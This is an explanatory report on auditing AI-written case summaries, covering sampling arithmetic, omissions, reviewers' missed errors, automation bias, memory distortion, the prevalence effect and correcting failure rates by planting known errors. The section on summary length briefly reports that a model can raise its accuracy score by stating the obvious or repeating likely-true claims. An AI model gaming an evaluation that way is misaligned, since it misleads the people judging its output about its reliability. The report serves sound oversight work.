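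Whether 57% is enough depends on the stakes. Let *V* be the benefit of relying on a sound summary and *L* the loss from relying on a bad one. Bańka and Chudziak show that relying on a summary that passed is worthwhile only if it is sound with probability at least *L*/(*V* + *L*). If the loss is four times the benefit, the threshold is 80%.

### How true claims dilute the errors

Suppose the model adds 40 true claims to the 40-claim summary. The two errors remain just as harmful, but they now make up 2.5% of the claims instead of 5%, so five checks are less likely to hit one. Sound summaries would have passed anyway, so the overall pass rate rises only because more bad summaries pass, which makes each pass weaker evidence. With enough padding, *q* approaches 100%, and a pass gives the reviewer almost no information.

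The table assumes that half of all summaries are sound and that each bad one contains two wrong claims.

| Claims in the summary | Bad summaries that pass five checks | All summaries that pass | Passed summaries that are sound | Checks needed for 80% to be sound | Checks needed for 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 22% | 61% | 82% | 5 | 7 |
| 20 | 55% | 78% | 64% | 10 | 13 |
| 40 | 76% | 88% | 57% | 20 | 27 |
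| 80 | 88% | 94% | 53% | 40 | 53 |

Reaching 80% takes 5 checks for a summary of 10 claims but 40 checks for one of 80. Here the reviewer wants to know whether there are any errors at all, and the number of errors stays the same as the summary gets longer. The earlier result, that batch size hardly affects how many summaries an office must check, was about a failure rate. At a fixed rate, a larger batch contains more failures to find.

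Bańka and Chudziak tested the formulas on FEVEROUS and FEVER, two public collections of factual claims labeled by whether the evidence supports them. FEVER uses only text as evidence, while FEVEROUS also uses tables. For each setting, they assembled 1,000 sound sets of claims and 1,000 bad ones, and simulated 20 random checks of each set. When two claims were wrong and five were checked, the share of bad sets that passed rose from 0.220 to 0.880 on FEVEROUS as the sets grew from 10 claims to 80, and from 0.222 to 0.878 on FEVER. With five wrong claims, it rose from 0.003 to 0.720. Checking more claims helped, but not by a lot. In sets of 80 claims with five wrong, checking ten claims instead of three reduced the share that passed from 0.819 to 0.500.

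These results were almost certain to match the formula closely, because the simulated checker picked claims at random and read the correct answer from the label. The wording of the claims therefore made no difference. The experiments confirm the arithmetic, but they don't test whether real summaries and reviewers fit the assumptions.

### Do longer summaries contain more errors?

A model that writes more has more chances to be wrong, so a fixed number of errors describes padding well but not every longer summary. Bańka and Chudziak therefore also tried bad sets in which 20% of the claims were wrong at every length. In these tests, the probability that a passed set was sound fell only from 0.819 at 10 claims to 0.761 at 80, because five checks usually find an error when one claim in five is wrong.

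Errors can be much rarer than that. Asgari and colleagues found fewer than one invented sentence for every two notes. Suppose each claim has a 1% chance of being wrong, independently of the others. Checking five claims then gives no information about the rest, and a summary of n claims that passes the check is entirely correct with probability 0.99ⁿ⁻⁵. This is 95% for 10 claims, 70% for 40 and 47% for 80, compared with 90%, 67% and 45% without any checking. So a pass gives less assurance about a longer summary even when the error rate per claim is the same.

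Errors may grow even faster than that. In *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality* (2025), Zhao, Liu and colleagues asked GPT-4o for biographies of different lengths. The share of correct facts fell from 94.5% at about 100 words to 90.5% at about 500. Errors in neighbouring facts had a correlation of only about 0.1, and errors further apart had no detectable correlation, which is close to the independence assumed above. But GPT-4o wrote the biographies from memory, and accuracy fell mainly because it ran out of facts it could recall reliably. That may not apply to a model summarising a file, because the file supplies the facts.

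*Hallucinate at the Last in Long Response Generation* (Yang, Yoon and colleagues, 2025) found that when three of four models summarized long documents, the end of the summary was the least faithful to the source. For the longest documents, the faithfulness score of one small model, Llama 3.1 8B, fell from 0.76 in the first fifth of its summaries to 0.61 in the last fifth. The fourth model, from Mistral, showed no such decline, and newer models may not either. A reviewer who checks only the first five claims does not have a random sample, and with some models she would be checking the most reliable part of the summary.

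### Checking the most consequential claims first

A random check is as likely to cover a job title as an eviction date. Suppose eight of the 40 claims in a housing summary concern the household's priority, a deadline or anyone's safety, and one of those eight is wrong. Eight random checks would include the wrong claim 20% of the time, while checking the eight high-stakes claims would include it every time, for roughly the same effort. The reviewer would learn nothing about the other 32, but an error there would not make the summary fail by the office's own standard.

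Wanner, Azzopardi and colleagues (2025), in *All Claims Are Equal, but Some Claims Are More Equal Than Others*, measured how easily minor correct claims can hide a serious error. They took GPT-4o's answers to 6,733 questions and had the model falsify the most important fact in each. For questions with a single right answer, responses contained about 22 claims each, and the share of correct claims fell only from 82.6% to 76.6%. Among the roughly four claims per response that GPT-4o had ranked as vital, the share fell from 72.8% to 48.7%.

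Focusing on vital claims helped much less with open-ended requests, such as for someone's biography. GPT-4o ranked 11 of 29 claims as vital, and falsifying one reduced the share of correct vital claims only from 82.7% to 75.4%. A request to summarise a case file is just as open-ended until someone states what decision the summary is for. An office that has written down which errors make a summary fail has already largely decided what to check.

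A list made up only of names, dates and amounts, which are easy to look up, would miss many serious errors. Of the 191 invented sentences that Asgari and colleagues found, 56 involved negations and 20 involved causes. The hospital summary correctly reported the intubation but wrongly attributed it to septic shock. Qian and Ge (2026), in *From Output Quality to Auditability*, give a hypothetical example of the same problem. A report lists test scores of 58.1 for a new method and 52.3 for an older one, a gain of 5.8 points. Both scores are correct, but they come from different versions of the test. Confirming the 58.1 would take 40 minutes of computing time, while comparing the names of the two versions would take a reviewer three seconds. The claim to check first is the one on which the conclusion depends, and it is often about a cause or a comparison.

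The location of past errors can also help in choosing which part to check. Asgari and colleagues found that the section most prone to serious inventions was the plan for the patient's care, which is also the part the next doctor acts on. Williams and colleagues found that the same section was the most prone to inventions and inaccuracies.

In *Risk Is Not Review Value*, Park, Kim and colleagues (2026) rank whole answers for review, but their formula could also rank claims. They multiply the chance of an error by its impact and by how easily a reviewer could correct it, then divide by the cost of the check. They compared this ranking with one based only on the chance of error, using 720 short answers, half of them wrong. Under each ranking, almost all of the 144 answers selected for review were wrong. The evidence was enough to correct about 102 of the wrong answers selected by the full formula,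 compared with 43 under the simpler ranking.

But it did so by favouring wrong numbers. In one run, it left unreviewed every answer that overstated the scope of its evidence, and across the test it left more harm uncorrected when errors were weighted by severity. For a case file, ease of correction should probably count for little, because a wrong conclusion is worth finding even if it takes an hour to sort out.

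All of these calculations assume that a reviewer recognises a wrong claim when she checks it. In the study by Chung and colleagues, three clinicians judged each claim, and agreement on individual claims from machine-written summaries was 88.5%. It fell to 34% for claims that at least one clinician considered unsupported. Part of that drop is automatic, because one clinician's dissent was enough to put a claim in this group. If the reviewer recognises only 70% of the wrong claims she checks, the 40-claim summary with two errors passes 83% of the time instead of 76%. The difference is modest because most of the missed errors are in claims she never checks. Her mistakes matter far more when she checks every claim or picks the ones that contain the errors.

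### Omissions

A reviewer who checked every claim in Ms Rowe's summary and corrected the two errors would still not notice that it omits the visits from her former partner. The formula would give the corrected version a 100% chance of being sound, because it covers only the claims. If one summary in five leaves out something important, regardless of its other errors, checking claims cannot raise the chance that a summary is sound above 80%, and the 57% chance after five clean checks falls to 45%.

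Wanner and colleagues showed this directly in a test where they deleted the key fact from each answer instead of falsifying it. For questions with a single right answer, the share of correct claims was 82.6% before the deletion and 82.8% after it.

Omissions are common in summaries of long files. *GAVEL* (Dou, Mamut and Xu, 2026) compared 12 models' summaries of 100 civil rights cases with summaries by legal experts. For ten of the models, the share of the expert's details that they included was at least ten percentage points lower than the share of their own details that matched the expert's. The models had a checklist of 26 items to cover but still often left out rarer ones, such as settlements. In the study by Dua and colleagues, doctors' discharge summaries contained 6,301 facts that software could trace to the earlier notes, and a general-purpose model left out two thirds of them.

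A reviewer could look for omissions by sampling the source instead of the summary, but the source is longer, so a sample of the same size is less likely to include the omitted fact. If a consultation has 110 sentences and the summary leaves out one important one, reading ten sentences at random would find it 9% of the time. Listing the facts that a file of this kind should contain, looking for each one in the source, and then checking the summary for it is more efficient. The list will never be complete. Dou and colleagues found that 78% of the expert summaries contained facts outside the 26 items, with an average of about seven. The visits to Ms Rowe's building would be on a housing office's list only if someone had thought to include threats from people outside the household.

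### How long a summary should be

Bańka and Chudziak advise organisations to do more checks as the number of claims grows or to limit the length of the text. Extra checks can take a lot of time. Clinicians in Chung and colleagues' study spent 1,618 hours on 13,290 statements, each judged three times, or about 2.4 minutes per judgement. At that pace, the five checks needed for a 10-claim summary take 12 minutes, and the 40 needed for an 80-claim summary take more than an hour and a half.

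A shorter summary is easier to check, but cutting an important true claim creates an omission. Repetitions and facts that any reader would assume are the safest to cut. Leaving them in also makes a tool look better than it is. According to *Core* (2024), a model may be able to raise its accuracy score by stating the obvious or repeating whatever is most likely to be true. An office that compares tools by the share of correct claims should therefore count repeated claims once.

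A length limit also works better when the prompt specifies what must be kept. Asgari and colleagues compared two prompts that both asked for "ultra-concise" notes, on 25 consultations each. The later prompt added instructions to include all important negations, preserve quantities, and always record whether the patient had drug allergies. Major omissions fell from 24 to 10 and major hallucinations from 4 to 1. The prompts differed in several other ways, so the added instructions may not explain all of the improvement.

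An office that needs long summaries could ask that each summary start with a short list of the facts that decide the case, citing where each one appears in the source. A reviewer could then check all ten or so facts, and the office could label the rest of the summary as unchecked background.

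## How often human reviewers miss errors

Reviewers often miss errors in the claims they check, although the calculations so far have mostly assumed that they catch every one. Their detection rate, the share of errors they find, ranges from about a quarter to four fifths in the studies that allow an estimate. Most of this research comes from medicine, and much of it covers draft messages and discharge documents rather than summaries of long files.

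### Trusting, skipping and overlooking

Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated system's recommendations and disregard information that contradicts them. *Augmentation or erosion* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of studies of doctors who use AI, reports that researchers first described this bias in aviation and later in medicine. Over-reliance is a broader term for depending on a system more than its accuracy justifies. An official who acts on unchecked summaries may be relying on the tool about as much as she should if it almost never fails, but she is over-relying on it if it fails one time in ten and a mistake could lead to someone losing their home.

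Suppose a housing officer reads in a summary that Ms Rowe has severe asthma. The officer may believe it because the last 50 summaries seemed fine. She may have doubts but no time to open the call notes. Or she may open the notes, see "asthma", and miss the word "mild" before it. The error stays in the file in all three cases, but the remedies differ. A warning that AI makes mistakes might help an officer who believes the summary, but it won't give a busy officer time to check or help anyone read the notes more accurately.

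The detection rate depends on how often reviewers check the source and how many errors they find when they do. Suppose the officer compares 70% of summaries with their sources and finds 80% of the errors in those. In the other 30%, she notices one error in ten because something looks odd. Her detection rate is 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.1, or 59%. If she found every error in the summaries she compared, the rate would rise to 73%. If she instead compared every summary and still found 80% of the errors, it would rise to 80%. Omissions are harder to catch without the source, because a summary that leaves something out seldom looks odd.

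The 70% comes from *Trusted but Not Fully Verified* (Stoiacovici, Tănase and colleagues, 2026), a survey of staff at a large Romanian hospital in early 2026. Of those surveyed, 56 used AI at least weekly for clinical documents. Most of them used ChatGPT, typically for discharge summaries and referral letters. These 56 users said they checked an average of 70.3% of outputs line by line before adding them to the record. Almost two thirds had come across at least one error that could have affected a patient's care.

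These are self-reported estimates, and fewer than half of the invited staff replied. Respondents may have wanted to appear careful, which would make 70% too high. Checking "line by line" also does not necessarily mean checking against the record, since a doctor can read every line of a letter just to see if it makes sense. On the other hand, some respondents may have skipped only low-risk outputs, which would be reasonable.

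Users who trusted the tools more reported checking less, although the correlation was modest (−0.31). Those who had found a serious error reported checking 74% of outputs, compared with 64% among the others. People who check less also find fewer errors, which gives them less reason to lose their trust. These figures therefore don't show that trust makes people check less, or that finding a serious error makes them check more.

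People who distrust AI text do not necessarily check it. The regular users in Romania gave the accuracy of AI text an average trust score of 44 out of 100, and 73% of them worried about factual errors, almost the same share as among their colleagues (77%). In *First Impressions* (2026), a study of AI summaries read alongside user reviews, most participants were sceptical of the summaries and said they preferred the reviews. Yet the summaries were the more influential source about twice as often as participants ranked them as such, and they often swayed people who had marked them as unhelpful. Those readers had much less at stake than an official deciding a case, but asking officials whether they trust a tool is still a poor way to find out how much they rely on it.

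### Faulty replies that doctors approved

Biro and colleagues measured missed errors directly in a simulation published in *npj Digital Medicine* in 2025. PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* reports that 20 primary care doctors from 13 clinics reviewed 18 AI-drafted replies to patients' messages and could edit each reply before "sending" it. Four of the drafts contained errors. One misspelled a medicine's name and another gave outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination, according to Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages*. A third overlooked urgent signs of a possible blood clot, and the fourth treated a child's diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes, as a stomach bug.

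Epocrates reports that 13 to 15 of the 20 doctors failed to deal adequately with each error. Only one doctor corrected all four errors. Between 35% and 45% sent each faulty draft unchanged. Afterwards, 90% said they trusted the drafts, and 75% thought the drafts were safe to use.

Between seven and nine doctors sent each of the four faulty drafts unedited, while 13 to 15 left the error in place. So for each draft, at least four doctors, and perhaps as many as eight, edited the text without correcting the error.

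The doctors checked replies to patients rather than the summaries an official would check. They had a short message to read instead of a long file, and they needed medical knowledge more than a painstaking search through a transcript, which should have made the errors easier to find. But they knew that no real patient would receive the replies, and they might have taken more care in their own clinics. The group was also small. If 13 of 20 doctors miss an error, the 95% confidence interval for the share of all such doctors who would miss it runs from 41% to 85%.

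### Whether experience and training help

In one experiment, very experienced radiologists resisted wrong AI suggestions considerably better than inexperienced ones, but still got most of those cases wrong. The experiment, by Dratsch and colleagues, is described by Sánchez. In it, 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with the help of suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish the product's credibility, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms rated correctly fell from 80% to 20% among inexperienced readers and from 82% to 46% among very experienced ones.

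Trained reviewers can still be misled by errors. In a trial of 44 doctors who had all completed a 20-hour course on AI, those who received advice with deliberate errors in three of six cases reasoned less accurately than those who received unaltered advice. The trial included no untrained doctors, so it can't show how much worse they would have done.

Some of this effect is not specific to AI. When researchers gave doctors the same wrong advice and attributed it to either AI or a human expert, the doctors' accuracy fell by a similar amount. An official who would accept a colleague's faulty summary will probably accept a model's too, so an office that compares AI summaries with its old manual ones should assume that readers missed errors in both.

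The experiment closest to the problem of omissions tracked the eye movements of ten breast-screening readers in the UK's National Health Service as they examined 60 sets of images with and without software that marked suspicious areas. On the cancers that the software failed to mark, their median sensitivity was 71% without the software and 39% with it. The readers apparently took the absence of a mark as a sign that nothing was there. Similarly, an officer whose summary does not mention the visits from Ms Rowe's former partner may read the call notes less carefully than if she had no summary.

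Both imaging experiments contained far more errors than a normal working day would, and the readings did not affect patients, so the percentages do not apply directly to practice. The readers had one advantage over most officials, because the image they needed to catch the software's errors was already on their screen.

### Why edits are a poor measure

Edits can be misleading evidence that staff are reviewing AI drafts, although organisations often use them this way. *Doctors Miss AI Errors in Emergency Discharge Summaries* (Yesil, 2026) describes a trial that shows this in a children's emergency department. The researchers randomly assigned 153 children to receive discharge documents that staff had assembled from a standard template or that a language model had drafted. They analysed 117 documents, 58 of them with AI drafts.

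Doctors edited 48 of the 58 drafts (83%). They removed 18 of the 22 unsupported additions but corrected only 6 of the 22 abbreviations that the model had expanded wrongly. In total, they fixed 24 of these 44 errors (55%).

The table shows these results alongside the most serious error in the simulation by Biro and colleagues. The intervals for the trial assume that its errors were independent, which is doubtful if several occurred in the same document.

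| Error in the draft | Dealt with | Detection rate | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Child's diabetic emergency treated as a stomach bug | 5 of 20 doctors | 25% | 9% to 49% |
| Abbreviation expanded wrongly | 6 of 22 errors | 27% | 11% to 50% |
| Unsupported addition | 18 of 22 errors | 82% | 60% to 95% |

The gap between the two types of error in the children's trial is so large that it is unlikely to be due to chance, even with such small numbers. A probable explanation is that an invented statement contradicts what a doctor remembers of a child she has just examined, while a wrongly expanded abbreviation can be plausible. "MS", for example, may mean multiple sclerosis or mitral stenosis, a narrowing of a heart valve. If the notes contain only the initials, a reviewer comparing them with the summary will see no contradiction unless she works out what the initials meant. A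 single detection rate for all errors would hide this difference and would change with the mix of errors.

None of the 117 final records contained a discrepancy that the raters considered seriously consequential. Only 58 documents were AI-assisted, however, so the true rate of serious discrepancies in such documents could still be as high as about 5% (the upper 95% limit by the rule of three). The trial took place in one department, and the published counts cover two types of error and exclude omissions.

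In a pilot at the hospital system NYU Langone, Small, Austrian and colleagues (2025) compared how much doctors edited AI and human summaries of the same hospital stays (*Evaluating Hospital Course Summarization by an Electronic Health Record–Based Large Language Model*). They took 100 admissions from December 2023, each with one summary by the patient's own clinicians and one by a model. Ten junior doctors read each patient's record for ten minutes, then spent up to three minutes improving each summary, without knowing who had written it. The doctors changed 31.5% of the AI text and 44.8% of the human text.

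Eight senior doctors then compared the edited versions, also without knowing their origin. In 129 of 200 ratings, they judged the two versions equally free of false statements. They rated the version that began as human text better in 52, usually only slightly, and the version that began as AI text better in 19. So the AI text received fewer edits but ended up with more errors, though the senior doctors considered it more complete.

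Small and colleagues list automation bias among the possible causes. Simple deference to a machine is less likely, because the junior doctors did not know which accounts the model had written, although some may have recognised the style. Fluent prose may have made them less careful, regardless of who they thought had written it. The AI drafts may also have contained more errors to begin with, but nobody counted the errors before editing, so the pilot gives no detection rate. The pilot also used an older tool, built on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, whose text limits meant it had to summarise summaries, which often garbled the order of events. Small nevertheless told Becker's Hospital Review, in *How NYU Langone is combating ‘automation bias’*, that busy people are especially prone to copying and pasting text without thinking about what an error in it might lead to.

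More sophisticated ways of measuring edits do not help much. The pilot also used software to score how much editing changed the meaning of each account. The junior doctors changed almost a third of the AI text, but the score moved by only 2.4%, which suggests that they mostly trimmed and reworded it. Such a score can be just as misleading as a character count. Deleting "no" from "no drug allergies" could kill a patient, but it hardly changes either measure.

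Edits can also make a draft worse. In a South Korean study reported in JUCM, an urgent care medicine journal, six emergency doctors wrote discharge notes for 50 cases with and without AI. The notes they produced by editing AI drafts scored higher than the notes they wrote alone, but slightly lower for completeness than the unedited drafts (4.23 against 4.34 out of 5). Presumably the doctors cut some details that the raters would have kept.

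To measure how many errors reviewers find, someone has to compare the original draft, the final version and the source document. An error counts as found if it is in the draft but not in the final version. The office therefore has to keep the draft, but many systems overwrite it as soon as the user starts typing.

### More favourable evidence

Stanford's pilot is more reassuring than most of these studies. TechTarget reports that the tool produced 1,274 drafts for 384 discharges and that the 11 doctors used its text in 57% of cases. The doctors assessed 100 unedited summaries for safety and rated 88% as having no potential for harm. The omissions they reported typically involved plans for stable long-term conditions, uncertainty about a diagnosis, or details the draft mentioned but did not stress enough. The researchers concluded that doctors could identify these omissions during review and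 that none changed the immediate treatment.

The count includes only omissions that the doctors noticed. The pilot therefore suggests that the errors doctors notice in such summaries are mostly minor, but it can't show what share of errors they notice. The 100 assessed drafts also may not represent all 1,274, unless doctors chose them without regard to quality.

There are also good reasons to expect better results at Stanford than in the older studies. The doctors were treating the patients themselves, and the drafts came from a newer model. According to *MedFactEval and MedAgentBrief*, which describes the tool, the model tags each new statement with the note it came from, then searches the finished draft for unsupported claims. A doctor who wonders about a statement can go straight to the right note, which is much easier than an official's task of checking a summary against a 60-page transcript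 without references.

### When a summary changes what the reader remembers

Many reviewers check a summary against their own memory, as the UC Davis doctors did. An official who conducted an interview may also feel no need to open the transcript. This kind of check works only if reading the summary doesn't change what the reviewer remembers.

Sim, Eiger and Kohno (2026), in *AI-Enabled Human Memory Manipulation*, tested whether misleading AI-generated summaries change what people remember of a video. Participants watched a short animated video in which a car hit a pedestrian at a junction with either a stop sign or a yield sign. One or two days later, they read an AI-generated summary of the video and took a memory test. According to SmarterArticles' *AI Summaries Rewrite Memory* (2026), the researchers had edited some of the summaries to name the wrong sign. Among the 328 participants in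 the analysis, it reports, 83.6% of those who read an accurate summary chose the right sign, compared with 44.8% of those who read a misleading one.

There were only two possible answers, so the second group did no better than guessing. But they still remembered some of the video, since 96.6% of participants correctly said whether the scene took place by day or at night, a detail the summaries did not distort.

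The result fits decades of research on eyewitnesses. In 1978 experiments that SmarterArticles also describes, Elizabeth Loftus and colleagues showed 1,242 people slides of a similar accident. Misleading information misled people more when they received it just before the test than straight after the slides. This is a problem for offices, because officials often read the summary immediately before they decide the case.

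An earlier experiment used written articles, which are closer to a case file. PsyPost's *Conversational AI can increase false memory formation* reports that some participants read an article and then an AI summary of it, which was either honest or contained false statements. They then had to recall whether particular points had appeared in the original. Pat Pataranutaporn, one of the researchers, told Deccan Herald (*AI doesn't just lie, it can make you believe it*) that people who received misleading summaries or chats also remembered less of the true information and were less confident about the true points they did recall.

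Neither experiment shows how often this happens at work. A road sign in a 25-second clip means little to the viewer, while an interviewer who asked about a date because the case depends on it may remember it much better. The participants were also taking a memory test, and someone told to look for errors might read more suspiciously. The video experiment didn't test whether leaving a detail out of a summary weakens the reader's memory of it, although that may matter more. When Sim and colleagues asked two AI models for 20 summaries of the clips, 19 failed to mention that the car hit the pedestrian.

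The experiments weaken one argument for user review, that someone who was in the room will know if the summary is wrong. Reading the summary may make her less sure of what happened. This could partly explain the low rates of serious concern at UC Davis, but nobody has checked whether it does.

### Why rare errors are easier to miss

People are more likely to miss what they are searching for when it seldom appears, which psychologists call the prevalence effect. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, 2005), volunteers looked for tools in cluttered images. They missed 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one, and 30% when only one image in 100 did.

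The main reason seems to be that people learn when to stop looking. A searcher who finds something in every second image has good reason to keep looking until she is sure, but after 80 empty images she gives up sooner, usually without missing anything. She also becomes more willing to dismiss a doubtful shape as harmless, since almost all of the earlier ones were.

Reviewing summaries is similar. An official who opens the source 50 times and finds nothing wrong learns that opening it is usually a waste of time. She can also give up much earlier than the volunteers could, by never opening the source, so the effect might well be stronger for text than for images.

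The evidence that it carries over is only indirect. Medical Economics reports that Biro and colleagues suggested their doctors may have become less vigilant because most of the drafts were sound. They could not test this because they used only one error rate, four drafts in 18. The Romanian users who had met a serious error reported more checking than the rest, which fits the same explanation, but there are other possible explanations. A proper test would give several groups of reviewers the same faulty summaries mixed with different numbers of sound ones. None of the reviewer studies described here did that.

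If the effect does apply, improving a tool brings less benefit than the drop in its failure rate suggests. Suppose that 10% of an office's summaries fail and users catch 80% of the failures. Out of 10,000 summaries, 200 failures get through. If the supplier then reduces the failure rate to 1% and users stay as vigilant, only 20 get through. But if users relax and catch only half, 50 get through. The number of uncaught failures then falls by a factor of four instead of ten, and people affected by a failing summary are less likely to have the error caught than they were with the worse tool.

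The effect also complicates tests of reviewers. An office that hides errors in every fifth file to see who notices will probably overestimate how well its staff detect errors, since they will soon realise there are errors to find. Their detection rate could be much lower on an ordinary day, when one summary in 100 fails.

### User review as the only safeguard

Many organisations rely on user review alone and describe it as human oversight. In a housing office that produces 10,000 summaries a year, a 5% failure rate would mean 500 failing summaries. If officers caught errors as well as the emergency doctors caught unsupported additions, about 90 of the 500 would go uncorrected. If they did only as well as those doctors did with abbreviations, about 365 would. If they missed two thirds, as doctors did on average with faulty drafts in the simulation by Biro and colleagues, about 330 would.

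The office's rate could fall anywhere in this very wide range, or outside it. The doctors in these studies were experts on the subject, and those in the children's trial and at Stanford were treating the patients. A housing officer who reads a summary of someone else's call has neither advantage and will probably do worse, except with obviously absurd claims.

Relying on user review makes most sense when errors are obvious and easy to correct later. The favourable studies suggest that serious errors rarely remain after the person who treated the patient reads a good draft. Missed errors may not matter much if a summary only helps an officer find the right page of a file and she reads that page before acting. User review also covers every summary, so no office should abandon it because it is imperfect.

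Human review is a weak safeguard when an official decides from the summary itself. The errors most likely to get through are plausible distortions and omissions, and a decision can depend on these without anybody noticing. Telling staff to be more careful is unlikely to change that, since experience and training did little to protect the doctors.

The greater weakness of relying on users to catch errors is that an office with no other check can't tell how many they miss. Edit counts and trust surveys don't reveal missed errors. Only an audit of a sample of the summaries they have used can do that, and the auditor will miss some errors too.

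## Correcting for missed errors and helping checkers find more

Checkers miss some errors, so the failure rate they report is usually too low. An office can correct the rate if it measures how often its checkers miss failing summaries and how often they fail sound ones. It can also help them find more errors, although some aids mainly make checkers more trusting.

### What missed errors do to a sample

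Suppose that 5% of summaries fail and a checker notices 60% of the failing summaries she reads. Each summary she picks then has only a 3% chance of showing her a failure (5% × 60%). With a failure rate *p* and a detection rate *s*, the number of checks needed for a 95% chance of finding at least one failure becomes

*n* = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − *ps*), rounded up.

She needs 99 checks, while a perfect checker would need 59. If she noticed only a quarter of failures, as doctors did with the worst error in Biro and colleagues' simulation, she would need 239.

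A clean sample is also weaker evidence when checkers miss failures. The rule of three becomes 3/(*sn*), where *s* is the share of failures that checkers find. If they find 60%, 100 checks with no recorded failures put the upper limit on the failure rate at about 5% instead of 3%. Missed failures also weaken acceptance rules. Suppose an office checks 100 summaries and accepts a batch with up to two recorded failures. If checkers found every failure, a batch with a 5% failure rate would pass 12% of the time. If they find 60%, they record failures at a rate of only 3%, and the batch passes 42% of the time.

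False alarms make the error rate look higher than it is. A checker who wrongly fails 2% of sound summaries has a 70% chance of reporting at least one failure in 59 checks, even if every summary is sound. A colleague can catch false alarms by re-examining only the few summaries she failed, whereas catching missed errors would mean re-examining all the ones she passed, which is almost the whole audit.

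### Correcting the failure rate

A checker reports a failure either because she found a real one or because she wrongly failed a sound summary. If *f* is her false alarm rate, the failure rate she observes, *o*, is on average

*o* = *sp* + *f*(1 − *p*).

Solving for the true failure rate gives

*p* = (*o* − *f*) / (*s* − *f*).

This is the Rogan-Gladen estimator, published in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. Epidemiologists call the detection rate "sensitivity". They call the share of healthy people the test correctly clears "specificity", which here is the share of sound summaries that the checker passes, or 1 − *f*. In those terms, the formula is (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

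The numerator subtracts *f*, the rate she would report if every summary were sound, from the observed rate. The denominator subtracts *f* from *s*, the rate she would report if every summary failed. With an observed rate of 12%, a detection rate of 60% and a false alarm rate of 2%, the corrected failure rate is 0.10/0.58, or about 17%. If 172 of 1,000 summaries fail, she catches 103 of them and wrongly fails 17 of the other 828, which makes 120 and matches the observed 12%.

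The estimated true rate depends a lot on the detection rate. The same 12% would mean a true rate of 43% if she found a quarter of failures, but 13% if she found four fifths. Edwards, Zivich and colleagues suggest trying a range of plausible values when nobody has measured the two rates (*The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification*, 2026). Some combinations give impossible results. For instance, an observed rate of 1% with a false alarm rate of 2% gives a negative failure rate, so either the assumed false alarm rate is too high or the sample had unusually few flagged summaries by chance.

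Measured rates are uncertain too, and this widens the confidence interval. If the office checks *n* ordinary summaries, and measures *s* on *m* summaries known to fail and *f* on *r* known to be sound, the variance of the corrected rate is approximately

[*o*(1 − *o*)/*n* + *p*²*s*(1 − *s*)/*m* + (1 − *p*)²*f*(1 − *f*)/*r*] / (*s* − *f*)².

Suppose the 12% came from 400 summaries. If the office knew both rates exactly, the 95% interval would run from about 12% to 23%. If it had measured them on 50 failing and 200 sound summaries, the interval would run from about 10% to 25%. Checking more ordinary summaries reduces only the uncertainty in the 12%, so the margin would not fall below about 5 points even with an unlimited sample. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, apply the same correction to language models that grade text. They suggest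 starting with a pilot of about ten known items of each kind and using the results to decide how many more of each to test.

When failures are rare, the false alarm rate matters most. Edwards and colleagues give the example of 225 pregnant women in East Africa, 12 of whom (5.3%) tested positive on a rapid HIV test. Correcting for the test's errors reduced the estimate to 2.4%, but the standard error was 3.7 points, so the true rate could have been anywhere from zero to almost 10%. About four fifths of the variance came from the false alarm rate, which an earlier study had measured on only 32 people without HIV. An office with a low failure rate therefore needs to test its checkers on many sound summaries.

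An office must also measure both rates under conditions like those of the audit. If checkers miss more errors in interpreted calls than in ordinary ones, and the office is comparing the two groups, it must measure and apply a separate detection rate for each.

### Planting known errors

One way to measure the detection rate is to plant errors in copies of sound summaries, mix the copies with ordinary ones, and count how many the checkers find. If they find 30 out of 50, the detection rate is 60%, give or take about 14 points. Someone must first check the original summaries unusually carefully to make sure they are sound.

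Realistic errors are hard to make, especially omissions. When Fox and colleagues built a test set of clinical notes, they found that 32% of the facts they considered removing appeared in more than one place. They tried 126 times to remove every trace of a fact, but a panel of AI models approved only 71 of the results. In most of the others, the fact was still there or the note no longer read naturally. An office could instead reuse errors from its past audits. Those are realistic, but because somebody has already managed to find them, they will make checkers look better than they are.

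Airports have used planted errors for years. They project images of guns, knives and bombs onto X-rays of passengers' bags, and under EU rules, screeners who miss too many have to retrain. For *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022) had 51 screeners at a European airport rate 600 of these images. The screeners judged 34% to be unrealistic, because the object seemed to float or pass through something else, or because no terrorist would have put it there. Screeners at the airport found 88% of the planted threats, but Riz à Porta and colleagues think this probably overstates how many real ones they would find. Comparisons between screeners are more reliable, because those who find more planted threats also do better in certification tests. Likewise, an office can probably trust planted errors more for comparing two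 checking methods than for measuring an exact detection rate.

The number of planted errors also matters, because of the prevalence effect. According to *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats*, rare targets lower both the detection rate and the false alarm rate. A test with many planted errors will therefore overstate both rates, and each overstatement makes the corrected failure rate too low. If a checker's detection and false alarm rates are 60% and 2% in the test but 50% and 1% in ordinary work, and the checker fails 12% of summaries, the true failure rate is 22%, not 17%. An office that audits 50 summaries a week could avoid most of this problem by planting one error a week, which would give it about 50 results in a year.

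Planting errors can also improve detection. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, had 102 students search for a letter T that appeared in one out of ten displays. The students found more of the real targets when the researchers added 50 displays with a known target and gave feedback after each one. When there were two possible targets, however, the students improved mainly at finding the one that the researchers planted more often. If an office plants only wrong dates, its checkers may therefore improve mainly at finding wrong dates.

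The main danger is that a planted error reaches a real case. The office should plant errors only in copies made for the audit, keep the correct summary in the case file, and prevent anyone from exporting the copies. Airport software tells screeners that a threat was fictional as soon as they spot it. Audit software should reveal the planted error after every verdict, even when the checker missed it, so that no checker is left believing something false about a real person. Planting errors in user review is much riskier, because an official who misses one may base her decision on it. Even if the office corrects her in time, the memory experiments suggest that the false detail could stay in her memory.

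### Checking the same summaries twice

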